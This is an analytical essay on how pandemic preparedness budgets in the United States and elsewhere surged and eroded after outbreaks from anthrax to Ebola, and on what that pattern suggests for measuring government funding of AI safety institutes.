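# Panic-and-neglect cycles in pandemic preparedness funding and what they suggest about government AI safety budgets

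## Preparedness budgets, AI safety institutes and the idea of neglectedness

Pandemic preparedness is the work a society does before an outbreak so that it can find and contain one. It includes disease surveillance, laboratories that can identify an unfamiliar pathogen, emergency operations centres and vaccine research. Governments pay for much of this work. Many public health writers believe that the funding rises during or just after an outbreak and gradually falls once attention fades, a pattern they call the panic-and-neglect cycle.

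Since 2023 several governments have also begun to fund public bodies that test advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models for dangerous capabilities. These budgets are new, and some of the bodies have already changed their names or aims. If their funding turns out to be as unsteady as pandemic funding, that will cause problems for the bodies and make it harder to judge from government spending how neglected the risks from AI are.

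### The phrase "panic and neglect"

Jim Yong Kim, then president of the World Bank, said on 4 April 2017 that the same thing happens every time: "panic, neglect, panic, neglect" (Edwards 2017, *Pandemic response a cycle of 'panic and neglect,' says World Bank president*). He was speaking at the Skoll World Forum, a yearly meeting of social entrepreneurs in Oxford. His example was the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, an insurance scheme that the Bank had designed after the 2014 Ebola epidemic to get money quickly to countries with an outbreak. Kim said he had fifteen donors when he first talked about the scheme and two at the end, Japan and Germany.

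Seven weeks later the phrase appeared in the title of a report, *From Panic and Neglect to Investing in Health Security* (2017), by the International Working Group on Financing Preparedness. The World Bank had set up the group in November 2016 and provided its secretariat, and Peter Sands, a former chief executive of Standard Chartered Bank, chaired it. In the report, Sands and his colleagues described the usual approach to pandemics as "throwing money and resources at the problem when a serious outbreak occurs" and then failing to fund preparedness once it is out of the news. In *Financing of international collective action for epidemic and pandemic preparedness* (2017), a comment that Sands also signed, Yamey, Schäferhoff, Aars and colleagues wrote of "cycles of panic followed by neglect" and judged that the world had already entered a new phase of neglect. They pointed out that the World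 Health Organization's emergency contingency fund had received $37.65 million of its $100 million target by the end of April 2017.

It is unclear who coined the phrase. *Preparing for pandemics such as coronavirus* (2020), a Brookings commentary, credits Sands, but Kim's speech came before the working group's report. Reviewers of the Ebola response had already complained of the same habit in other words.

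Yong (2022) later gave the fullest statement of the claim in *America Is Zooming Through the Pandemic Panic-Neglect Cycle*. He wrote that governments first throw money and attention at a new pathogen, but then budgets shrink, memories fade, and the world is again unprepared for the next disease. He found this sequence in the United States after HIV, anthrax, SARS, Ebola and Zika.

The return to the starting point is the boldest part of the claim and the hardest to show. A budget can fall far from its peak and still settle above its old level, leaving the country somewhat better prepared than before. Yong made a milder claim on the radio programme Science Friday, saying that the investments make a country a little better prepared and that these gains eventually erode. Evidence on readiness was also thin when the phrase took hold. According to the World Bank's *After Ebola and Zika, Most Countries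 Still Not Prepared for a Pandemic* (2017), 37 countries had by then completed a Joint External Evaluation, a peer-reviewed assessment of their capacity to detect and contain disease, and 162 had not. Only two of the 37 had used the results to draw up plans with costs attached. These figures are good evidence of low readiness but cannot show a *return* to it, because the World Health Organization launched the evaluations only in 2016 and no earlier scores existed.

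Other writers use "panic and neglect" for only part of the sequence. *Breaking the cycle of panic and neglect* (2025), an editorial on the Asia-Pacific region, uses it only for the build-up of effort during outbreaks and the withdrawal of resources afterwards. In a National Academy of Medicine (2026) commentary on that year's Ebola outbreak, "neglect" means a failure to take appropriate action, which could happen even under a steady budget. A funding record can therefore show fairly directly whether spending surged and then eroded, but a claim about unreadiness also needs evidence about staff, laboratories and plans.

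Sands explained the pattern in his preface to the working group's report, writing that nothing happens when preparedness succeeds and that there are always competing priorities. On a World Bank blog he added that money is always easier to find for responding to an outbreak than for preventing one. His explanation fits political scientists' work on cycles of public attention and on voters who reward disaster relief more than prevention.

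### Preparedness money and response money

Preparedness spending pays for capacity that must exist before an emergency. Response spending pays for dealing with the emergency, such as treating patients, tracing contacts and buying vaccines in bulk. *Financing the Pandemic Cycle* (Fan, Kim and colleagues, 2024) places the boundary between them at the "trigger", the moment when a public health authority formally declares an outbreak, epidemic or pandemic. The paper also includes a prevention phase, for measures that stop a pathogen from reaching people or spreading fast, and a recovery phase. It notes that prevention and preparedness often happen at the same time, and budgets seldom separate the two.

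Spending on response is usually far larger than spending on preparedness. Fan and colleagues estimate that COVID-19 health support came to $91.6 billion over 2020 to 2023, most of it for response, and they put investment in preparedness on the order of $10 billion a year. Figures for preparedness alone can also differ in scope. Researchers at the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, writing for Think Global Health, estimated that development aid for pandemic preparedness totalled $6.5 billion from 1990 to 2021, less than one cent of every dollar of health aid. That total is smaller than Fan and colleagues' figure for a single year, so their figure must cover more than development aid.

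The following hypothetical budget for a national health agency, in millions of dollars, shows what happens when an analyst adds the two kinds of spending together.

| | Year before the outbreak | Outbreak year | Four years after the outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness | 100 | 150 | 120 |
| Response | 0 | 850 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 1,000 | 120 |

The total falls by 88 percent, mostly because response spending ends, as it ought to when the outbreak does. Preparedness spending falls by 20 percent but still ends 20 percent higher than it began. If it had ended at 90 instead of 120, the total would have fallen by 91 percent, almost the same figure, although the agency would have less capacity than before the outbreak. An analyst who saw only the totals could hardly tell a lasting improvement from a complete relapse.

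Some funding is hard to classify as either preparedness or response. Donors to Kim's insurance facility had to pay before any outbreak, but the facility would pay out only for response. The World Health Organization's contingency fund is similarly mixed. A loss of donor interest in such funds is clear evidence that donors' attention has moved elsewhere, but weaker evidence that surveillance teams and laboratories have lost money.

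### How legislatures provide the money

In US budget law, an authorization establishes a programme and may set a spending level for it, but it provides no money. Congress has to provide the money through an appropriation, which can be much less than the amount it authorized. The regular annual sum is the base appropriation. In a crisis, Congress may also pass an emergency supplemental, a one-off sum outside the regular budget that agencies can often spend over several years. Congress can later take back appropriated money by passing a law called a rescission.

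These terms matter because money from each source ends in a different way. Suppose the invented agency's extra $50 million for preparedness came entirely from an emergency supplemental and the agency used it to hire epidemiologists. When the supplemental runs out, the posts end without anyone voting to cut them, unless Congress raises the base appropriation to cover them. Sands warned against this kind of arrangement, writing that investing in preparedness is an ongoing requirement and cannot be a one-off.

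A supplemental can also mix both kinds of spending, such as money for field hospitals and money for permanent laboratories, so the word "emergency" on a bill does not show what the money was for. Figures in headlines can mislead too, because they may include money that was authorized but never appropriated, or money from an old supplemental that Congress has since rescinded.

In Britain, by contrast, the Treasury sets multi-year limits for each department in a spending review, and Parliament approves the money each year. A unit inside a department may have no separate line in any law, in which case the only public figure for its planned funding is often the one ministers announce.

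Adjusting all these sums for inflation, which gives the change in real terms, can reverse the impression that the cash figures give. If prices rise by 3 percent a year, the invented agency's final $120 million buys about what $103.5 million bought in the year before the outbreak. The agency therefore kept about 8 percent of its increase in real terms, compared with 40 percent in cash.

### AI safety institutes and neglectedness

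An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, whatever its current name. Its staff might check how much a model can help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, try to bypass the developer's safeguards, and publish methods for other testers. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, around the international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and other governments followed from 2024. The British body became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and was called CAISSI by October 2026. Most of an institute's spending counts as preparedness because it needs engineers, computing power and access to models before a dangerous model appears.

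Neglectedness means how few resources a problem receives. Grant-makers and others who choose between causes use it as a rough guide to what additional resources would achieve, particularly in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and careers do the most good. They reason that the first people to work on a problem take the best opportunities, so the thousandth researcher usually adds less than the tenth. But a problem may receive little money because nobody can do anything about it, so they also consider how large and how tractable it is.

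Any estimate of neglectedness needs a figure for current spending, which can be hard to get from a government budget. Part of an institute's money may go to aims other than the risk under comparison, and the share that does go to that risk is called the relevance share. The budget may also disappear before the risk does, and counting it at less than face value for this reason is called a persistence discount. The date of the count can matter too. The invented agency's total pandemic spending was $1,000 million in the outbreak year and $120 million four years later. Someone comparing those totals might conclude that the field had become more than eight times as neglected, though preparedness spending had fallen by only a fifth.

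### Three measures for every case

The first measure, the size of the surge, compares preparedness funding at its peak with funding in the year before the crisis. It keeps base and emergency supplemental appropriations separate where records allow.

The second is how much of the increase remained after three to five years. By then much of the one-off money has usually run out, and a legislature has had several chances to move the work into the regular budget. AI safety institutes had no budget before they were founded, so for them the years are counted from the founding rather than from an outbreak. The British and American institutes don't reach three years until November 2026, so their records so far allow only an early assessment.

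The third is whether the money still bought the same amount of work, measured in staff, grants, laboratories or completed tests. An agency with an unchanged appropriation may fail to hire, send its grants out late or pay more for the same equipment. The delivery gap is the difference between the money appropriated and what it produces. Even a small gap does not prove safety. The researchers writing for Think Global Health cite comparisons between countries in which traditional measures of preparedness, such as health-care capacity, had no meaningful link to COVID-19 outcomes. Trust in government was more closely related to infections and vaccine uptake.

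Donor figures in the Brookings commentary show a small decline after 2015 in dollars but a larger one as a share of health aid. The figures cover "global functions", meaning health work that benefits many countries at once, such as vaccine research and pandemic preparedness. In 2017 dollars, donors gave $5.9 billion for this work in 2013, $7.3 billion in 2015 and $7.0 billion in 2017. Its share of all health aid was 23 percent in 2013, 29 percent in 2015 and 24 percent in 2017.

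As a share of health aid, funding appears to have gone through a full cycle and almost returned to where it began, but nearly four-fifths of the increase in dollars remained in 2017. The two measures differ because total health aid grew in the meantime, by roughly $4 billion on these figures. According to the commentary, most of the rise was money for epidemic preparedness and response after Ebola, and donors did not sustain it. But because that category combines preparedness with response, some of the fall may only reflect the end of the Ebola response. Two years is also too short a period to judge what lasted, and the figures don't show how many staff or laboratories the money paid for.

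## From SARS to the 2009 influenza pandemic

Yong listed anthrax and SARS among the events that set off a cycle of panic and neglect in the United States. The budget record supports him on anthrax. Letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the autumn of 2001, weeks after the attacks of 11 September, and Congress put large sums into preparedness within months. By contrast, SARS, a severe respiratory disease that spread from China in 2003, barely affected US appropriations. A third scare, over the H5N1 strain of avian influenza, led to billions of dollars in funding from late 2005, mostly for vaccines and drugs.

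### Anthrax money and SARS money

The federal government had taken an interest in bioterrorism a few years before the anthrax letters of 2001. *Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID-19* traces that interest to 1998, when President Clinton reportedly read a novel on the subject and pressed for stronger defences. A budget table from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which seems to date from shortly before the attacks, lists between $57 million and $75 million a year for upgrading state and local capacity. The equivalent line for fiscal year 2002, which began in October 2001, was $940 million, at least twelve times as much.

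President Bush signed a $2.9 billion bioterrorism appropriation in January 2002. According to *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories, $1.1 billion of it was for preparedness, disease surveillance and hospital capacity for a surge of patients. Many of the country's roughly 2,000 public health laboratories hired staff and upgraded their equipment, but their spending rose only briefly. Biodefense funding across the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes CDC, rose from $294 million in 2001 to about $4 billion by 2005, according to a government chart, *HHS Biodefense Funding*. That total also covers research, stockpiles and food defense.

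CDC's budget line for state and local preparedness peaked at $1,039 million in fiscal year 2003, but SARS is unlikely to have caused the peak. Congress passed that year's regular appropriations in February 2003, before the World Health Organization issued its global alert about the disease in March. Part of the peak was money to prepare for smallpox, which officials feared as a weapon (McKillop and Lieberman 2024, *The Impact of Chronic Underfunding on America's Public Health System*). The line fell by 12 percent in fiscal year 2004, the first year for which Congress wrote a budget after the alert. Congress did begin to fund pandemic influenza separately that year, but the administration had requested this in February 2003, also before the alert.

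The funding most clearly tied to SARS was $16 million in the Iraq war supplemental of April 2003, which CDC received to prevent and control the disease. That was less than 2 percent of the year's funding for state and local preparedness. SARS killed nobody in the United States. It may have made Congress more willing to act on avian influenza two years later, but SARS itself did not produce a measurable surge in funding.

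### The influenza supplementals of 2005 to 2009

H5N1 killed six people in 1997, and by late 2005 it had spread through Asia and into Europe. Hurricane Katrina had just raised doubts about how ready the United States was for disasters. In November 2005 the Bush administration asked Congress for $7.1 billion in emergency funding. The Office of Management and Budget (2005) assigned $6.242 billion of this to stockpiling vaccines and antiviral drugs and speeding up vaccine development, and $251 million to detecting and containing outbreaks around the world.

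Congress provided $3.8 billion in December 2005 and another $2.3 billion in June 2006, about 85 percent of the administration's request. No pandemic was under way, so nearly all of this money was for preparedness. The Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic Influenza* (2007) explains the shortfall. The administration wanted HHS to receive its share in three yearly installments, but Congress funded the first two and never provided the third, $1.16 billion for fiscal year 2008, as emergency funding.

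The table shows HHS funding for pandemic influenza in millions of dollars, using figures from that briefing and a later one, the Congressional Research Service's *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic*. It leaves out about $63 million of general preparedness funding in 2006, some of which HHS could spend on influenza.

| Fiscal year | Regular appropriations | Emergency supplementals |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 50 | 0 |
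| 2005 | 99 | 83 |
| 2006 | 0 | 5,590 |
| 2007 | 138 | 0 |
| 2008 | 299 | 0 |
| 2009 | 815 | 6,391 |

Nearly nine-tenths of the money came through emergency bills. The drop after 2006 was less abrupt than it looks, because HHS could keep spending the emergency money, which had no expiry date.

Loss of interest is also a poor explanation for the low figures of 2007 and 2008. The administration asked for $352 million in regular influenza money for 2007, but Congress funded most of the government that year at the previous year's level. Lawmakers then tried twice to add $625 million to Iraq war funding bills. President Bush vetoed the first bill, and Congress removed the influenza money from the second before passing it. The administration had objected to using emergency money, saying that its $1.19 billion request for 2008 already covered the need. In November 2007 Bush vetoed a health spending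 bill that contained $764 million for pandemic influenza, and HHS eventually received $299 million for 2008.

Congress then raised regular funding for pandemic influenza to $815 million in an act of March 2009, several weeks before anyone identified the new H1N1 strain that caused that year's pandemic. This was sixteen times the 2004 amount, and it came more than three years after the H5N1 scare, with no new outbreak in the news, so it fits poorly with a simple cycle of panic and neglect. Some of the increase may have made up for the third portion of the 2005 request.

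For H1N1, the Obama administration asked for $2 billion and for permission to move almost $7 billion out of existing HHS accounts. Congress approved $7.65 billion in June 2009, more than three times what the House and Senate had earlier proposed, according to *Congress approves $7.65 billion for pandemic flu response* (2009), a news report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. HHS received $1.85 billion at once, and the president could request a further $5.8 billion by documenting the need for it. By November he had requested $4.5 billion of that, mainly for vaccine, antiviral drugs and a vaccination campaign. Most of the 2009 money was therefore for response, whereas the earlier supplemental in the table was mainly an investment in readiness.

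That investment had some effect. The Congressional Research Service judged in November 2009 that earlier planning had generally streamlined the response to H1N1, although vaccine arrived later than officials had predicted. A federal assessment published in January 2009 found that states were best prepared in surveillance, laboratory work and distributing drugs and vaccines, and weakest in planning for patient surges and for keeping non-health services running.

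State and local health departments received part of both supplementals. Congress set aside $600 million for states from the 2006 supplemental and at least $350 million for state and local departments from the 2009 one. According to *Public Health Emergency Response (PHER) Grant (2009-2010) for H1N1 Influenza Pandemic*, CDC eventually administered $1.4 billion in one-off H1N1 grants. That was almost twice its regular budget line for state and local departments that year. Neither surge led to a lasting increase in the regular line.

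US spending on health security abroad was also roughly flat between spikes. *The US Government and Global Health Security*, from the health policy research organisation KFF, puts funding for the main programmes at $390 million in fiscal year 2006 and $402 million in 2017, with supplemental funding for particular outbreaks in between.

### Grants to states and hospitals

Since 2002, two programmes have paid for much of the preparedness outside the federal government. CDC's Public Health Emergency Preparedness agreement (PHEP) funds surveillance, laboratories and emergency staff in health departments. The Hospital Preparedness Program (HPP), run by another part of HHS, pays hospitals, ambulance services and health departments to prepare together. These two and a third programme, for epidemiology and laboratories, awarded about $21.2 billion from 2002 to 2017, according to GAO, Congress's auditor.

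CDC's *Public Health Preparedness* lists the budget line that contains PHEP for every year from 2002 to 2009. The right-hand column below roughly adjusts those figures for inflation using the GDP price index, which McKillop and Lieberman also use to adjust CDC's budget.

| Fiscal year | State and local preparedness ($ million) | In 2002 prices |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 940 | 940 |
| 2003 | 1,039 | 1,020 |
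| 2004 | 918 | 880 |
| 2005 | 919 | 850 |
| 2006 | 823 | 740 |
| 2007 | 767 | 670 |
| 2008 | 746 | 640 |
| 2009 | 747 | 640 |

The budget line in the table fell 28 percent from its peak in cash terms and about 37 percent in real terms. It fell by a tenth in 2006, although Congress voted more than $5 billion for pandemic influenza that year. According to CDC's *FY2013 PHEP Funding* (2013), CDC awarded $584 million in PHEP grants in 2013, or about $465 million in 2002 prices. Comparing the grants with the budget line slightly exaggerates the fall, because the line covers a little more than the grants.

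PHEP funding has since recovered in nominal terms but has not kept up with inflation. It rose from $651 million in 2016, according to HSToday, to $735 million in 2024, but in 2002 prices it fell from about $500 million to about $440 million. It was still $735 million in 2025 and 2026, according to Trust for America's Health's *Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) Cooperative Agreement* (2026). The group, which also published McKillop and Lieberman's report, campaigns for more public health funding and wants $1 billion for PHEP. CDC (2024) has given health departments a five-year projection of $3.27 billion for 62 recipients, but the money depends on Congress appropriating it.

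HPP's funding fell further. Congress first appropriated $124.5 million for the programme in 2002 and provided about $500 million in 2003 (Trust for America's Health first reported $498 million and now uses $515 million). HHS awarded about $332 million in 2013. The programme's budget then fell by $100 million, or a third, in fiscal year 2014, according to Trust for America's Health (2018). *Reexamining Health-Care Coalitions in Light of COVID-19* reports that it was down to $275.5 million by 2020. The wider budget line that now includes HPP was $305 million in 2024, which McKillop and Lieberman calculate is nearly two-thirds less than in 2003 after inflation.

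The Trump administration proposed ending the Hospital Preparedness Program (HPP) in its fiscal year 2026 budget, which described the programme as "wasteful and unfocused," according to E&E News' *Hospitals use this program to evacuate in disasters*. States led by both parties told KFF Health News that they could not readily replace the money. The programme survived, with $240 million for July 2026 to June 2027, according to HealthcareNOW Radio's *ASPR Hospital Preparedness Program Continuation Guidance* (2026). But Trust for America's Health warned in *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System* (2026) that the administration's request for 2027 would substantially reduce state and local preparedness.

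Published estimates of the decline in state grants vary. Watson, Watson and Sell (2017), in *Public Health Preparedness Funding*, put it at 31 percent since 2002. *Strengthening US Public Health Preparedness and Response Operations* gives 40 percent from a peak in 2006, but CDC's table shows no peak that year. The most likely explanation is that the higher figure includes some of the one-off influenza money, in which case part of the 40 percent decline is only the end of that supplemental funding. Alabama, Alaska and Arizona all received larger awards in 2006 than in 2005, according to the state tables in CDC's *Public Health Preparedness: Mobilizing State by State*, though the national figure fell.

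Adjusting for inflation affects the size of the decline as much as the choice of starting year does. State and local preparedness funding fell 28 percent in cash terms, from $940 million in 2002 to $675 million in 2020. After inflation, it fell nearly 50 percent, according to *New Report Shows Uneven COVID-19 Response Was Years in the Making*.

### Fading attention, recession and spending caps

The state grants never fell back close to their level before the anthrax attacks. Five years after the 2003 peak, about 70 percent of the increase remained in cash terms and about 60 percent after inflation. In 2013, about 40 percent of the inflation-adjusted increase remained. "Erosion" describes this decline well, but "neglect" is too strong for the first five years.

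The recession can explain only part of the decline. It began in December 2007, too late to have influenced budgets up to fiscal year 2008. By fiscal year 2008 the state line had lost $293 million, almost two-thirds of its cash decline from 2003 to 2013. The true share is probably higher, because the 2013 figure counts only grants. In February 2008 Trust for America's Health said that funding for public health and hospital preparedness had fallen by a third in five years, according to CIDRAP's *HHS announces preparedness grants for public health, hospitals*.

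Fading attention does not explain all of that early loss. Some of the 2003 money was a special increase for smallpox. According to a White House review of the hospital grants, the administration cut them in 2004 to fund a new biosurveillance initiative, which was another kind of preparedness. Political support also continued. *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs* (Watson and Watson, 2017) describes sixteen years of support from both parties and from Presidents Bush and Obama. Fading attention probably did matter, since funding for states kept shrinking while a newer threat drew billions, but budget figures alone cannot separate its effect from that of ordinary competition for money.

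General spending limits matter more after 2010. The Budget Control Act of 2011 capped the appropriations that Congress votes each year, and automatic cuts in March 2013 took about 5 percent from most domestic programmes. CDC's core funding stayed relatively flat from 2011 to 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The Hospital Preparedness Program (HPP), however, lost a third of its funding in 2014, just after Congress had loosened the caps. This was far more than an even share of the cuts. The caps may have forced a cut somewhere, but they don't explain why HPP lost so much, because Congress still chose how to divide the total.

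Local health departments, which depend heavily on state and local taxes, suffered most from the recession. The National Association of County and City Health Officials counted more than 51,000 local health department jobs lost after 2008, and *Strengthening US Public Health Preparedness and Response Operations* cites this figure to argue for restoring PHEP. *The Covid-19 pandemic in the United States* puts the loss at more than 55,000 positions by 2017. Even in 2013, 27 percent of local departments reported a smaller budget than the year before, according to *Adapting to the Changing Climate*.

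Cuts to PHEP can account for only a small part of these losses. According to McKillop and Lieberman, PHEP now wholly or partly supports nearly 6,000 preparedness staff, and local departments lost more than eight times that many jobs. These losses still weaken preparedness, because responding to an outbreak also takes nurses, inspectors and clerks paid from other budgets. An analyst who followed only the federal preparedness budget lines would miss most of this delivery gap.

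Some of the capacity from the anthrax years lasted. CDC reported that all or nearly all health departments could mobilise staff for an emergency, plan with health care providers and distribute vaccines and drugs, which was not true before 2001.

### Canada after SARS

SARS did lead to new institutions in Canada, where it killed 44 people, most of them in the Toronto area. A national committee under David Naylor, dean of medicine at the University of Toronto, recommended a federal public health agency in October 2003. The government founded the Public Health Agency of Canada the following year, and it still exists. Ontario also bought about 55 million N95 respirators, the close-fitting masks that protect health workers from airborne infection.

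The national agency lasted, but by 2017 more than 80 percent of Ontario's emergency medical stockpile had expired, according to the province's Auditor General. The federal Auditor General reported in 2021 that the agency had not been adequately prepared for COVID-19. It had not fully tested its response plans or solved long-standing problems in sharing health data with the provinces. These audits are stronger evidence that capacity was lost than that funding fell.

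## The 2014 Ebola epidemic and the end of its emergency money

The Ebola epidemic of 2014 spread through Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, infecting more than 28,000 people and killing more than 11,000. That December, the US Congress approved $5.4 billion in emergency funding. Most of it paid for the response, but roughly $900 million was for helping poorer countries detect and contain future outbreaks. The CDC held most of that $900 million and had to commit it by September 2019, so we can follow preparedness money from the vote to its expiry.

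### What Congress voted

In November 2014, President Obama asked Congress for $6.18 billion to fight Ebola, including a $1.54 billion contingency fund, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2015 Funding to Counter Ebola and the Islamic State (IS)*. Congress refused the contingency fund but provided $5.41 billion for immediate needs, about $760 million more than the president had requested for them. The largest additions were $500 million in economic aid for the affected region and $400 million for readiness at home, including hospital treatment centres. Some of the domestic money went through the Hospital Preparedness Program, which had lost a third of its regular budget in the previous fiscal year.

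The table breaks down the supplemental funding by purpose, using account figures from KFF's *The U.S. Response to Ebola*. USAID is the US Agency for International Development, which at the time ran most American foreign aid.

| Purpose | $ million | Deadline for committing the money |
|---|---|---|
| Response and recovery abroad | 2,834 | None for about half, 2016 to 2019 for the rest |
| Health security abroad, CDC | 597 | September 2019 |
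| Health security abroad, USAID | 312 | None |
| Domestic readiness and response | 1,147 | September 2019 |
| Research and development | 515 | September 2016 for most |

Federal agencies had already put more than $770 million into the Ebola response, and USAID used part of the supplemental to replace money it had spent. Congress required the agencies to report regularly on their spending, but a year later KFF found that none of the reports were public.

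The two health security rows make up about 17 percent of the total. This money funded most of the US contribution to the Global Health Security Agenda, a partnership that the United States and other countries launched in 2014 to help countries prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States promised to fund this work in 17 countries.

### The transfer to Zika

In February 2016 the Obama administration asked Congress for about $1.9 billion to fight Zika, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause serious birth defects. Republican leaders pressed the administration for months to use leftover Ebola money first, according to The Washington Times (2016). On 6 April the White House partly conceded, announcing that it would redirect $589 million, including $510 million from Ebola accounts. Congress did not pass a Zika bill until late September, when it provided $1.1 billion.

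The case for the transfer rested on the unspent balance. *Obama's Zika Request Can Be Paid for With Ebola Funds*, in the conservative Daily Signal, counted about $2.77 billion that agencies had not yet committed. But a large balance is normal in the second year of a five-year programme and does not mean the money is spare. Shaun Donovan, the White House budget director, warned that the shift would weaken work in West Africa unless Congress replaced the money, according to Healio's *White House calls for additional Zika funding* (2016).

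Most of the Ebola money that moved came from outside the health security programmes. The Congressional Research Service's *Zika Response Funding* (2016) traces $295 million of it to USAID's economic aid account. By late 2015 agencies had committed only about $130 million of the $712 million in that account, and their authority to commit the rest ended in September 2016, so some of the $295 million might have lapsed anyway. Another $80 million of it went to CDC for further work on Ebola.

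The Global Health Technologies Coalition warned in *President will redirect Ebola funds for Zika* that health security programmes could stall if the administration drew on CDC's accounts. The transfer may have delayed some projects, but it did not permanently shrink the largest fund for health security. CDC eventually committed $596 million of its $597 million, according to GAO's *Global Health Security* (2021).

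### How a funding cliff forms

A funding cliff occurs when temporary money runs out but the costs it covers continue. CDC's health security work came close to one in 2019, for reasons that had little to do with any decision to abandon the programme.

The money had an end date because Congress provided it through an emergency supplemental. Emergency money did not count against the 2011 spending caps, while a larger base budget for CDC would have competed with everything else in the regular budget. The supplemental therefore let Congress pay for five years of health security without cutting another programme.

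CDC then spent it on placing staff overseas, training epidemiologists, equipping laboratories and helping health ministries run emergency operations centres, all of which need money every year. Before 2015, CDC had never had an appropriation specifically for global health security, but it had a regular budget line of about $58 million a year for related disease work abroad. The supplemental added an average of $119 million a year, so temporary money made up about two-thirds of the total.

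Congress had little reason to raise the programme's regular budget while the supplemental funding lasted, because the programme looked fully funded each year and any increase would have counted against the spending cap. According to PolitiFact, the regular budget was still only a little over $50 million when officials began to worry that the supplemental funding would expire.

Congress usually settles a year's budget within a few months of the start of that year, but an agency needs more time than that to close an overseas office. Outside the Beltway's *A Blast from the Past* quotes an official who told the Washington Post that CDC had to plan ahead because staff, leases and property agreements all needed long notice. CDC began warning its country directors in January 2018, twenty months before the money expired and well before Congress would write the 2020 budget. If Congress had then repeated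 the old regular budget, funding would have fallen by about two-thirds without a vote to cut it.

Some of the damage can come before the money expires. In Government Executive's *The CDC Is About to Fall Off a Funding Cliff* (2018), Linda Venczel of PATH, a global health nonprofit, said in early 2018 that people were already packing their bags and looking for other jobs. Others in the article worried about losing relationships with local officials, which a later appropriation cannot immediately restore. These accounts are good evidence that the uncertainty did harm, but they don't show how many people left.

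USAID faced a milder version of the problem because its Ebola money had no expiry date and it also had regular health security funding. From 2015 to 2019, it committed $343 million from the Ebola appropriation and $312 million from its regular account, according to GAO. Its emergency money could still run out, but the agency was less dependent on it.

### The 39 countries

The Wall Street Journal reported on 19 January 2018 that CDC planned to scale back or end its epidemic prevention work in 39 of the 49 countries where it operated. From October 2019, CDC would focus on ten "priority countries", including India, Kenya, Liberia and Nigeria, according to The Hill's *CDC to cut global disease prevention efforts by 80 percent*. The 39 countries facing cuts included China, Haiti and the Democratic Republic of Congo.

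Headlines described this as an 80 percent cut. That figure matches the share of countries affected (39 of 49), so it is a poor measure of how much money or staff CDC would have lost. A Washington Post editorial in KFF's *Funding To Support CDC's Frontline Outbreak Response Efforts* pointed out that the plan also left alone CDC's overseas work on polio, malaria, HIV and tuberculosis.

In March 2018, about seven weeks after the Post took up the story, Congress passed a spending law that gave CDC an extra $50 million for global health security, according to GHTC's *Global health and medical research saved from the chopping block*. The administration had proposed cutting CDC's global health centre by a fifth. The increase brought the regular budget line to about $108 million, where it stayed in 2019. For 2020, the first year without emergency money, the administration asked for $149.8 million,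 a House committee proposed $133.2 million and a Senate committee proposed $208.2 million. Even the lowest proposal would have preserved, in cash terms, three-quarters of the earlier average of about $177 million a year in regular and emergency money combined.

Maureen Bartee, the CDC's associate director for global health security, later said the agency "did not have to cut back its work from 49 to 10 countries" because Congress had provided regular appropriations from 2018 to 2020. The Washington Examiner's *CDC denies Democrats’ claim Trump slashed funding to anti-pandemic programs* reported her statement in 2020, after several Democratic politicians had described the cut as fact. Outside experts told PolitiFact much the same thing. Bartee had an interest in defending her agency, but the appropriations support her account.

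Her statement rules out a withdrawal to ten countries, but some offices could still have shrunk or lost experienced staff during the months of uncertainty. In February 2020 InterAction (2020), an alliance of American aid organisations, was still asking for money to prevent a "rollback" in 39 countries.

Even after the correction, USGLC (2021), a coalition that campaigns for US spending on diplomacy and development, listed among its "key facts" that a loss of funding had reduced CDC's presence from 49 countries to about ten. Congress had prevented that cut three years earlier, but an analyst who relied on the sheet would record it as completed.

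### Cuts that the administration proposed

Several other threats to the money appeared only in budget proposals. For fiscal year 2018 the Trump administration proposed giving USAID $322.5 million in unspent Ebola funds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Global Health Assistance* (2017). Only $72.5 million of that was for health security, and the other $250 million was for malaria. Congress instead provided $73 million in regular health security money and allowed USAID to redirect another $100 million from its Ebola funds, according to USGLC (2018). For 2019 the administration proposed no health security money for USAID. For 2020 it requested $90 million, and Congress provided $100 million, according to InterAction's *Global Health Security* (2020).

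On 8 May 2018 the administration also asked Congress to rescind more than $15 billion, including $252 million left from the Ebola supplemental. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump is Protecting American Taxpayer Dollars* (2018) called this money "excess funds" from an epidemic that the World Health Organization had declared over in 2016.

The same day, the World Health Organization announced a new Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo, according to BioCentury's *Trump withdraws proposal to rescind Ebola funds* (2018). Four weeks later, the administration dropped the Ebola cut from the package because of the outbreak, according to AP's *White House drops plan to cut Ebola funding*. The House passed the rest of the package two days later.

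Congress never cancelled the $252 million. The money was in USAID's disaster assistance account, so cancelling it would have cut funding for emergency response, not for health security programmes. The episode still supports part of the panic-and-neglect explanation, because officials treated unspent money as waste once the epidemic had ended and changed their minds when the disease returned.

### Other donors and the World Health Organization

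The US government's regular budget for this work grew after 2016. However, donors' funding for global health functions fell slightly after 2015, according to the Brookings figures, and the World Health Organization's contingency fund was still far short of its target in 2017.

Both kinds of funding cover some response work, so neither is directly comparable with CDC's budget. They do suggest that funding lasted when a particular legislature had a budget line to expand. Voluntary contributions to an international fund had no such budget line behind them, and each donor could wait for another to pay.

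### What the money achieved

Nigeria contained an Ebola outbreak before Congress had voted any of this money, with the help of emergency capacity it had already built to fight polio. In July 2014 a traveller from Liberia brought the virus to Lagos, a city of well over ten million people. The government set up an Ebola centre modelled on its polio emergency operations centre, put the polio centre's deputy manager in charge, and moved doctors from the polio programme into the response. Health workers followed up nearly 900 contacts. Nigeria had 20 cases and eight deaths, and the World Health Organization declared the outbreak over that October.

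Luck helped too, since the first patient was visibly ill when he landed and went straight to a hospital, but the polio staff and systems clearly saved time. A count of pandemic preparedness spending would not normally include money for polio, so it would have missed the capacity that mattered most here.

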